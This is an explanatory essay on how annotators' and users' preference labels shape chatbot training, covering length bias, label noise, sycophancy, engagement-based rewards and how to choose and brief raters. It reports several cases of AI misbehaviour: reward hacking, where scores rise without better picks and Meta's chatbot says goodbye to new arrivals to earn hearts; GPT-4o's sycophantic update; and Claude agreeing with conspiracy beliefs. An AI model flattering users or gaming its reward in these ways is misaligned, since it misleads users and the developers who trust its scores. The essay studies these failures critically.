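The skew towards length in annotators' labels can be very small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the replies annotators chose were on average 2.87 words longer than those they rejected. Training can still amplify a slight skew, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which RLHF did so dramatically for length.

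Ferrara and colleagues measured how much of annotators' tastes a trained model picks up. They used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of 227 annotators. They also built an artificial dataset in which every reply ended with a signature, and simulated annotators favoured, on average, signatures with first names associated with women and with black people. They then trained two models with DPO, which trains directly on the recorded choices.

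| What annotators favoured | Log-odds in its favour | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names (simulated) | About 1.0 | 50%, 96% | 47%, 97% |
| Black-associated names (simulated) | About 1.0 | 52%, 99% | 52%, 99% |
| Longer answers (real) | 0.99 | 289, 385 tokens | 310, 378 tokens |
| Markdown formatting (real) | 0.98 | 58%, 62% | 56%, 57% |

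The amplification is clearest for the names. A log-odds of 1.0 means choosing the favoured name 73% of the time when the replies are otherwise equal, but the trained models used it at least 96% of the time.

The real annotators' preference for length also carried over to the trained models, with answers growing by about a third in the smaller model and a fifth in the larger one. Their preference for Markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points, was just as strong in the labels but barely changed the models' answers. The strength of a preference in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect the answers users see. The MultiPref results also can't show that users would dislike the extra length, because longer answers are sometimes better and the log-odds of 0.99 includes every win for a longer answer, whether or not it was the better one.

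In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. They rewrote replies so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with the majority choice of three people.

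Jargon is the most striking case. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one reply had jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. The results for lists are not good evidence of amplification. Annotators chose lists 65.5% of the time in the training data and reward models chose them 89.5% of the time on the rewritten pairs, but people liked lists about as much as the models did on those pairs.

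The evidence on vocabulary is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the version with further training, including DPO, used it 51.4 times. To see whether annotators' tastes could explain such changes, they recruited people from the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators. Participants chose between two versions of a scientific abstract, one with more of the overused words.

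Participants preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their simple test ignores that each person gave several ratings. Their regression accounts for this and implies a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%, so there may be no preference. When the version with more of these words contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose it 46.6% of the time.

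### Random errors and the tests that miss them

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied noise by swapping a random share of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training reward models on the result. The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the reply annotators chose. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

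The reward model had changed more than its accuracy suggests. It reversed its choice on about 11% of the test pairs, so roughly 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Its scores were also closer together. The average gap between chosen and rejected replies halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels used to train a small reward model, or 33% for a larger one. In the worked example, an error rate of 24% would halve the gap for the 70% preference. The narrower gap hardly affects accuracy, which measures only which reply scores higher.

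Random labeling errors can also bias a reward model toward longer replies. The correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about quality, but longer replies still tended to rank higher (rank correlation 0.39). Wu used the model trained on these labels to pick the best of up to 64 replies. Its picks were no better than random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But its own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

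The damage depended on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did little harm. Annotators' errors probably cluster on close pairs too, since even users were less likely to repeat a slight preference than a clear one. But Wu swapped every label in the group, which is worse than annotators are likely to do.

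Wu also tested for choice blindness, which is failing to notice that one's choice has been switched. Fifty people picked the better of two replies and then had to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases the screen showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star praised the other reply as "specific and accurate". This suggests that annotators are not very attached to their choices. The swaps came after people had chosen, so the test doesn't show that their original choices were wrong or measure how many labels in a real dataset are errors.

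### When inconsistency has a direction

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that removing inconsistent annotators shifted ratings upward, rather than only reducing noise, in a dataset where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much those ratings varied across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

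Chance may explain some of those flips, because each majority came from a random sample of only five people. Using only the consistent half changed the verdicts on 17 prompts compared with the whole pool, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11.

The measure may also count careful annotators as inconsistent, because someone who sees a big difference between a mild question about self-harm and a dangerous one will give varied ratings within that topic. Lower ratings from inconsistent annotators also do not necessarily reflect a more permissive view. Someone who answers at random will average about 50, which pulls down the average for very harmful prompts.

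A developer who removes inconsistent annotators may change how a chatbot behaves. Trained on the remaining labels, the chatbot might refuse more requests, and the developer can't tell from the labels whether that is an improvement. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### Why a ranking can survive errors that training does not

Developers also use annotators' labels to rank systems, and a ranking can look sound even when many of the labels are disputed. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared pairs of annotator pools that had judged the same replies in two datasets, MultiPref and the smaller MT-Bench. The main analysis kept only comparisons on which the annotators within each pool agreed with one another.

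| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pools | Crowd workers and experts | The benchmark's authors and recruited experts |
| Comparisons | 2,885 | 246 |
| Pools gave different labels, counting ties | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Pools chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| Models that changed rank | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because the analysis left out the harder cases. On MultiPref as a whole, the two experts who judged a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. The experts are also proxies, so these figures measure how far two groups of observers differ from each other, not from the people who would use the replies.

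The rankings survived because a model's win rate averages over many comparisons, where errors in its favour can offset errors against it. Suppose two chatbots each write long answers half the time. Annotators' preference for long answers will decide many comparisons, but it will help both chatbots equally often, so their win rates will barely change. But a reward model trained on those comparisons would learn to score long answers higher, and a chatbot trained with it would write more of them, so labels that are good enough for ranking chatbots may not be good enough for training one.

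The bias could then make the new chatbot look better than it is, because the same annotators would choose its longer answers more often if they compared it with the old one. Tests of what a model has learned can also fail to expose the bias. In Ferrara and colleagues' study, the smaller DPO-trained model predicted annotators' choices about 13 percentage points better when the replies differed in length than when they did not, so learning the preference for length improved its score. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to rely less on superficial features, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test, hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would not have known about the problem.

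Even the stable rankings were stable partly by luck. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the six MultiPref models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance of a change would be 86%, and with twenty a change would be almost certain. Voorhees's finding that the choice of judges made little difference to comparisons of search systems may also depend on how far apart the systems were.

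Jha did not train a reward model on either pool's labels, so the harm to training is a prediction. If the 9% of reversed winners are random, their effect might resemble that of Wu's 10% of swapped labels, which lowered accuracy only slightly. If most of them favour longer or more formal replies, a reward model could learn that preference and training could strengthen it. A developer with labels from two pools can check for this preference by counting how often each pool chose the longer or more formal reply when the two pools picked opposite winners.

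## When users' own ratings mislead

If annotators misjudge what users want, a developer could ask users instead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for doing this with Meta's chatbot, on the grounds that real users have goals, contexts and values that annotators often don't share. But people can be wrong about themselves, like the survey respondents who failed to report nearly half of the family benefits they received. A user's rating can mislead because the user can't check the answer, judges it before its results are known, likes being agreed with, or differs from the users who left no rating.

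### Answers that users cannot check

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may have to judge the reply by how it looks. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the answer they preferred. For about 800 of the conversations, an AI system checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for.

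The researchers then added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. On their scale, an extra unit of citations that supported the claim multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33 (coefficient 0.285), and an extra unit of irrelevant citations multiplied them by 1.31 (coefficient 0.273). Users therefore rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, perhaps because few users opened the links. The analysis is correlational, so something else about heavily cited answers may also have won votes.

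Users also favoured longer answers (coefficient 0.334). The preference was weaker for simple factual questions (0.156), so part of it probably reflects what people needed.

Some users do check citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and the coefficient for length was 0.141. The two platforms differ in their questions and chatbots as well as their users, but the contrast suggests that citations don't inevitably mislead users. Whether they do may depend on whether the user has the knowledge and patience to follow them up. The people who overrated fluent but wrong help with a crossword had no solution to check it against.

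### Ratings of the moment

Users can like a reply that later causes trouble. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It used an AI classifier to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those in which Claude wrote every message the user sent to a partner. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe.

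Some users may have changed their minds later. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." If their ratings had been collected when the draft appeared, it would probably have counted as a success.

Waiting longer to ask for a rating doesn't always help. In another group of about 50, users came to believe conspiracy theories or other false accounts after Claude agreed with them, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to lower their rating.

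Such cases were rare. The classifier found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot. The study also can't show how often users would have changed a favourable rating, because it compares groups of conversations rather than following individual users over time.

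*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that lasted three weeks. When people could choose a chatbot's style, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions.

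A rating at the end of the first conversation couldn't have reflected an effect that took weeks to develop. But these users' choice wasn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who knew about the effect might still think that feeling understood was worth it. To find out, researchers would have to tell people what had happened to them and ask them to rate the chatbot again.

### A liking for agreement

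Users may also rate a reply highly because it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. The increase was the same whether they read about a hypothetical situation or chatted with the AI themselves. They also had more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and morality.

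Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one AI model that differed only in their instructions. They tested how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the versions. The table's last two columns show how much higher people rated each version than the one told to put accuracy first, on five-point scales after statistical adjustment.

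| Instructions to the assistant | Right answers after pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the most accurate version least, but they never saw its greater accuracy, because the accuracy test used factual questions and the discussions were about matters of opinion. The instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have objected to its tone. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. Neither task is therefore clear evidence that users gave lower ratings to an assistant that had served them better.

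People also did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one with no special instructions, which was already quite agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants' ratings of quality rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell when responses became openly sycophantic. In most conditions, participants also found the most flattering responses less warm. If this holds more widely, training on users' ratings would favour flattery mild enough to escape notice.

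OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

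Users' approval also helped the update pass its final review. The small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, though none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

The episode is weaker evidence against users' ratings than it may seem. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and has not published a test of the thumbs data alone. It also doesn't say what the main reward signal was, so we can't conclude that annotators' ratings had kept sycophancy down. The experts noticed that something was wrong but did not identify it as sycophancy.

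*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI takes a more moderate view, saying this feedback is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces part of the company's first statement, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

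### Who leaves a rating

Even accurate ratings might come from people who aren't typical users. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, but Han and colleagues report that only about 0.1% of replies get one. Hearts are most common when people are bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or writing something personal. A developer who relied on hearts would therefore learn little about what people want for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

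Programmers' feedback looks quite different. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) analysed how senior software engineers responded to a coding assistant at work. An AI model classified each message by whether it implied a positive, negative or neutral view of the assistant's previous turn. Excluding the messages that opened each task, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The engineers tended to complain about failures and move on from successes without comment.

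The assistant's approval rate depends on how we interpret the neutral messages. If we leave them out, only 15% of the remaining verdicts are positive (3.5 ÷ 23.5). If we count them all as approval, the rate is about 80%. Neither figure is safe to use, since an engineer may also say nothing about a poor answer when it's quicker to fix the code by hand.

Asking more users for ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), a study of a games platform, argues that prompts for reviews can hide signs of trouble because they reach people who have stayed with a product. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users dislike an update and leave, and 720 of the remaining 800 are happy with it. A survey of the remaining users would show 90% approval, compared with 72% among everyone who tried the update. The researchers expect feedback buttons on AI assistants to have a similar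 problem but have no evidence from those assistants.

Differences in what people use a chatbot for can also mislead a reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore predict reactions by recognising what the user was doing, without judging how good the reply was.

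### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's replies to predict which would get a heart. They then trained versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
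|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

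The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Someone who is leaving may appreciate a warm farewell, but the training rewarded farewells in general, even to people who had just arrived.

The lower helpfulness score is harder to interpret because it comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. Part of the drop could reflect a difference in taste between annotators and users. But the hearts reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, so there is little reason to expect training on hearts to make a chatbot more accurate.

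Hearts seem to be related to more than momentary pleasure. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. But enthusiastic people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. The scores are therefore useful for predicting how users will react to a new version, but once the chatbot is trained directly to increase its score, it can do so by saying goodbye.

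Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. Users often didn't react to an early clarifying question, but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained to predict these reactions therefore scored wordy answers higher than clarifying questions, even though the question may have made the good answer possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly farewells are common.

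For these reasons, Meta's researchers used reactions from users only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies when selecting training examples, not directly in reinforcement learning. Trained annotators' preferences provided the main reward.

Nie and colleagues preferred the annotators' labels because the team could control the quality and mix of the data, which doesn't mean that the annotators understood users' interests better. The annotators' task was to choose the more engaging reply, and the final test of each new version was whether real users chatted more. Annotators' labels could mislead too. A reward model scored one new version higher than the old one more than 70% of the time, but users engaged less with the new version.

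### Would an observer do better?

Observers can see things that users miss, but some need training to do so. *What Users Cannot See* had 94 lay raters, all American adults, read an AI model's emotional-support replies to Reddit posts and mark whether each reply endorsed the poster's framing, for example by agreeing that somebody else was to blame. Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the lay majority caught 18 of them (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both trained raters saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

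The lay raters' overall opinions also didn't reflect how much the model endorsed posters' framing. It did so more when told to reply as a close friend than when it replied as a therapist, but the lay raters found the replies about equally helpful, scoring the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

These raters had not written the posts themselves, so the study shows a limit of lay observers and only suggests that users share it. People who wrote the posts might judge the replies less well, because it is pleasant to hear that you are right. They might also judge them better, because they know what they left out and may notice when a reply treats a guess as a fact. The trained raters are an imperfect standard, since they often disagreed with each other about endorsement. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, because sometimes the other person is to blame.

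There are three reasons to prefer an observer's rating to the user's. The observer may have expertise that the user lacks, like a lawyer who recognises a wrong deadline. The observer is also more detached, and gains nothing from hearing that the user is right. Finally, the observer can consider interests that the user is neglecting at the moment, such as keeping a friend or learning to do something without help.

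One objection is that observers also have values and may mistake them for expertise. A rater who believes that families should stay together may mark down a reply that supports a user's decision to stop seeing an abusive parent. The rater could justify the low rating as concern for the user's long-term interests, and the user would have no chance to respond. The third advantage is the most vulnerable to this problem, because nobody can look up what is good for a person in the long run.

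*Who's in Charge?* offers a partial answer by defining harm in terms of the user's own values. In its example, a doctor greatly influences a patient's choices, but whether that is harmful depends on what the patient thinks is in their best interest. This suggests testing a disagreement between user and observer by asking whether the user would change their rating if they knew what the observer knows. If they would, the user was missing information. If they wouldn't, the two disagree about values, and the observer needs some reason other than expertise to overrule the user. The test is hard to apply to people who can't or won't accept the information, like the users who went on believing in a conspiracy.

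Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she has 60 days to appeal against an eviction, when she has 30. She finds the reply clear and kind and gives it a thumbs-up, but a housing lawyer marks it as dangerous. The lawyer is right by the tenant's own standards, because the tenant wants to keep her home and would withdraw her thumbs-up if she knew the real deadline. But an annotator with no legal training would be no better than the tenant at spotting the error.

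Suppose a man asks for a wedding toast and prefers a draft with bad puns, while a professional speechwriter prefers a more restrained one. Explaining what the speechwriter knows about rhetoric might change the man's mind, but if he still wants the puns, he hasn't made a mistake. The speechwriter may be better at predicting whether the guests will laugh, but their reaction will determine whether that prediction is right.

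A distressed user's rating is harder to interpret, because the same reply raises several questions. A woman tells a chatbot that her sister has never cared about her and asks whether to cut off contact. The chatbot agrees that the sister is selfish and says that the woman deserves better. The woman feels comforted and gives the reply a heart.

The user is the best judge of whether the chatbot comforted her, and comfort has value. A trained observer may be the better judge of whether the chatbot treated one side of a quarrel as fact. She knows far more than the observer about her sister's behaviour, but neither of them can be sure what her sister feels. Whether to end the relationship depends on her values, though her answer may be different in a week. If she had written that she was thinking of killing herself, an observer trained to recognise the danger should be able to overrule her rating,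 because a mistake could be irreversible.

Users can be excellent judges when they have expertise and see the results quickly. The Qwen Team calls the user "the most ideal verifier" for coding tasks, and its results support using such feedback. The team trained one model to imitate the assistant's work in conversations with engineers, regardless of their feedback. It trained another to move towards work the engineers had approved and away from work they had rejected. Both models were tested on benchmarks that do not depend on whether the engineers liked the result. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, the model trained on feedback solved 59.8% of the problems, compared with 54.2% for the imitation model. On a private set of coding problems, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

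Even so, the Qwen Team allowed for users being wrong. For each message, the AI that classified the feedback recorded both what the engineer thought and whether the criticism was fair. If the assistant had followed its instructions correctly and the engineer still rejected the work, the AI could label the feedback both negative and unfair, which recorded the rejection without treating it as proof that the code was bad.

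### Sorting questions by who has the information

A developer can avoid much of the argument over whether users or observers are better judges by asking narrower questions. For each question, the developer should work out what knowledge the answer requires, then ask someone who has that knowledge at the time. If no one person knows enough, the developer should split the question further.

| Question about a reply | Who is likely to know | When to ask |
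|---|---|---|
| Is it true, and do its sources support it? | Someone with the skill and time to check | Before or after the user sees it |
| Did it address what the user meant? | The user | When the user has read it |
| Did the user like its style, or feel understood? | The user | Soon after reading |
| Did it treat a doubtful belief as settled? | A trained observer who can see the whole conversation | At any time |
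| Did the advice work? | The user, or a record such as a test result | After the user has acted on it |
| How did it affect somebody else? | That person | After it has affected them |

A single thumbs-up combines several of these answers. The tenant's thumbs-up is good evidence that she found the reply clear and kind, but almost no evidence that the deadline was correct. A developer could use such ratings to train the chatbot's tone and have a lawyer assess the legal content.

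The rule can't settle what to do when the answers conflict. Suppose the woman felt comforted, a trained observer found that the chatbot had endorsed an unproven accusation, and both are right. How to weigh the comfort against the endorsement is a question of values, and more information may not resolve it. If the developer combines the two labels into one score, the weights will determine the trade-off, so the developer should choose them openly and be ready to defend them.

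## Choosing, briefing and correcting annotators

Health researchers generally try to help a patient answer before they turn to someone else. *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 39 sources of guidance on proxies. The guidance for FACIT, a family of questionnaires on chronic illness, puts self-report first, then self-report with help from a neutral person, then with help from someone familiar, and a proxy last.

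A developer can work down a similar list, starting with the user. If the user lacks some knowledge, an expert can supply it before the user rates the reply. A lawyer could tell the tenant that she has 30 days to appeal, not 60, so that her rating would reflect the facts as well as her wishes. This takes an expert's time for every reply, so it makes more sense for legal and medical questions than for wedding toasts. If the user isn't available, the next choice is someone with the same need or the right expertise, then a well-briefed general annotator.

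### Asking users and filtering out careless answers

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two replies to the same message and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users know more about their own questions than annotators do, but have no particular reason to choose carefully. An employer can check annotators' work with test questions, but a developer can't check users this way because users choose what to ask.

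Cai and Li propose taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should prefer the stronger model's reply more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model half the time:

share of choices for the stronger model = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

Here m is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If m is 74%, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, one who clicks at random in 25, and one with an a of 0.5 in 31. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness and discards the choices of the least attentive.

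Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining choices. In four tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by one to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. Filtering made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

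The simulation leaves out the main risk because a reward model made every attentive user's choices, so they all had the same taste. A real user who likes brief answers may prefer the weaker model because it writes less, and the filter would treat that user as careless. Discarding such users would bias the data against brevity. A developer can check for this by seeing whether any discarded users consistently chose short replies, since random clicking should show no pattern.

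Filtering also doesn't correct the mistakes of careful users, such as rating a reply highly because it agrees with them. It also requires users to read some replies from a weaker model. Many people will never make 50 comparisons, and with only five it is hard to tell a careful user from a careless one.

### Finding a substitute

When users can't or won't judge replies, a substitute should share the part of their situation that matters for the question. A parent whose own toddler wakes at night is probably a better judge of sleep advice than a childless annotator of the same age and gender. Demographic matching alone did little to help the annotators who tried to identify emotions in other people's posts.

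A developer can also turn annotators into users by having them submit their own questions, as Google's search raters did. The developer may then need fewer judgments. But people leave out private questions, and annotators' questions may differ from the wider public's.

A limited number of user ratings can also help a developer choose who labels everything else. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft did this for its search engine, Bing:

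1. Microsoft collected ratings from people who had done a search for their own purposes, at or close to the time they needed the answer. They were employees, contractors and members of the public, and they marked results as good, neutral or bad.
2. The researchers turned these ratings into about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher had preferred one to the other.
3. They tried out different instructions for GPT-4 and kept the ones whose labels best matched the searchers' preferences.
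4. GPT-4 then labelled results in bulk, and every week trained assessors relabelled a sample to check for changes.

The table compares GPT-4 with three groups of people, all judged by how well they matched the searchers.

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Cost relative to typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers, with minimal training | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 |
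| Employees, mainly specialists in search metrics | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 with the best instructions | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than Microsoft's own specialists at 1/160 of the cost. The paper doesn't give any group's underlying accuracy. A 28% improvement over typical crowd workers would bring GPT-4 to 77% if those workers matched searchers 60% of the time, or to 90% if they matched 70% of the time. Microsoft also retrained part of Bing's ranking system on the new labels, which brought "about six months' relevance improvement in a single step."

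The searchers' ratings were essential for choosing the instructions. In a separate experiment on 3,000 documents from a public test collection, Thomas and colleagues wrote 42 paraphrases of the same instructions. Agreement between the resulting labels and those of the people who had written the search topics ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing in the wording showed which version would do better. The paraphrase that did best on half the documents beat the original wording on the other half in 989 of 1,000 random splits.

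### Where the Bing method may not transfer

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the accuracy and cost figures are out of date. The method still works with any labeller, human or machine, because it only requires comparing the labels with users' own judgments.

Web search is a fairly easy case, though, because the pages are public and judging them seldom requires private information about the searcher. Microsoft's collection also included descriptions of what people had been looking for. Thomas and colleagues expect labels to be less accurate for ordinary queries, which lack these descriptions. Many chatbot requests, such as "Make this shorter", also come without a description of what the user wants.

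AI judges may also go wrong when they do have personal information. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked three annotators and five AI models which facts about a user should affect the reply to a new request. The study used 3,969 pairs of a fact and a request, with the facts taken from the conversations of 47 real chatbot users. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked between 40% and 60%. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are newer than Bing's labeller but no longer the latest.

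Average agreement (kappa) was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and 0.30 between models and annotators. A developer who used several AI models to check one another could therefore mistake their agreement for accuracy. One small model labelled a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, on the grounds that the answer could "connect to creative processes." After training on annotators' labels, it no longer did this, and the share of its "relevant" labels that matched the annotators' majority rose from 27% to 61%.

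We don't know that the annotators were right, because nobody asked the 47 users. The researchers had also removed two pilot participants whose rates of "relevant" answers were unusual, which would have made the remaining annotators look more alike. Some users might want a chatbot to consider more of their circumstances than a stranger would think necessary. The Bing method could settle this if a few hundred users marked which facts should have affected the replies they received.

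### What to tell annotators

The measured gains from giving annotators more information about the user are small. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 people in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot conversations described earlier. Before chatting, participants had said how much they cared about seven qualities of a reply, such as factuality and creativity.

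The researchers predicted which of two replies to the same message a person had rated higher. A general model, given information about the replies but almost none about the person, was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how much several additions changed that figure.

| Addition to the general model | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about length and format in the person's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
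| Stated priorities, linked to how other people saw each chatbot | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Stated priorities, linked to features of the text | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| No personal information, but a better general model | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

Adding the most helpful personal information corrected about one prediction in 800. Improving the general model helped more than eight times as much, and adding demographic details made predictions worse.

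People differed consistently in how much they favoured longer replies. If those differences follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people gave length between 0.25 and 1.75 times the average weight. But participants typically had only six conversations, too few to estimate how much weight any one person gave it.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter replies in other conversations gave less credit for length, and this held when the researchers used only earlier conversations. The effect on average accuracy was small partly because few people made such requests. The software that searched the feedback found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter replies and 24% for longer ones, though it missed many indirect requests. For a user who has written "keep it short", using that request could improve accuracy by much more than the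 average gain.

Chen and colleagues tested statistical models that used people's general tastes. They did not test whether human annotators do better when they know why someone is asking. Their results are a good reason not to give annotators a profile saying that the user is 34 and values creativity, but much weaker evidence against telling them that a letter is meant to apologise to a sister.

The Bing researchers came closer to testing that second kind of information, though with GPT-4 rather than people. On the public test collection, a short description of what a query meant raised kappa by only 0.01 on average, and a fuller account of which documents would count as relevant raised it by 0.06. GPT-4 may have already had enough information about these public topics to infer what the searcher wanted, but it could not have inferred the history between two sisters.

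Asking GPT-4 to rate a page's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21, much more than either description. Thomas and colleagues say they have found separate ratings useful with human labellers too. The separate questions take little effort to add, and they help a developer see which part of a judgment annotators are getting wrong.

A useful briefing might therefore contain:

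- the purpose of the request, in the user's own words;
- earlier messages that bear on it, including what the user has already tried;
- any specific wishes about length, format or tone;
- separate questions about accuracy, fit to the purpose and style, before the overall choice.

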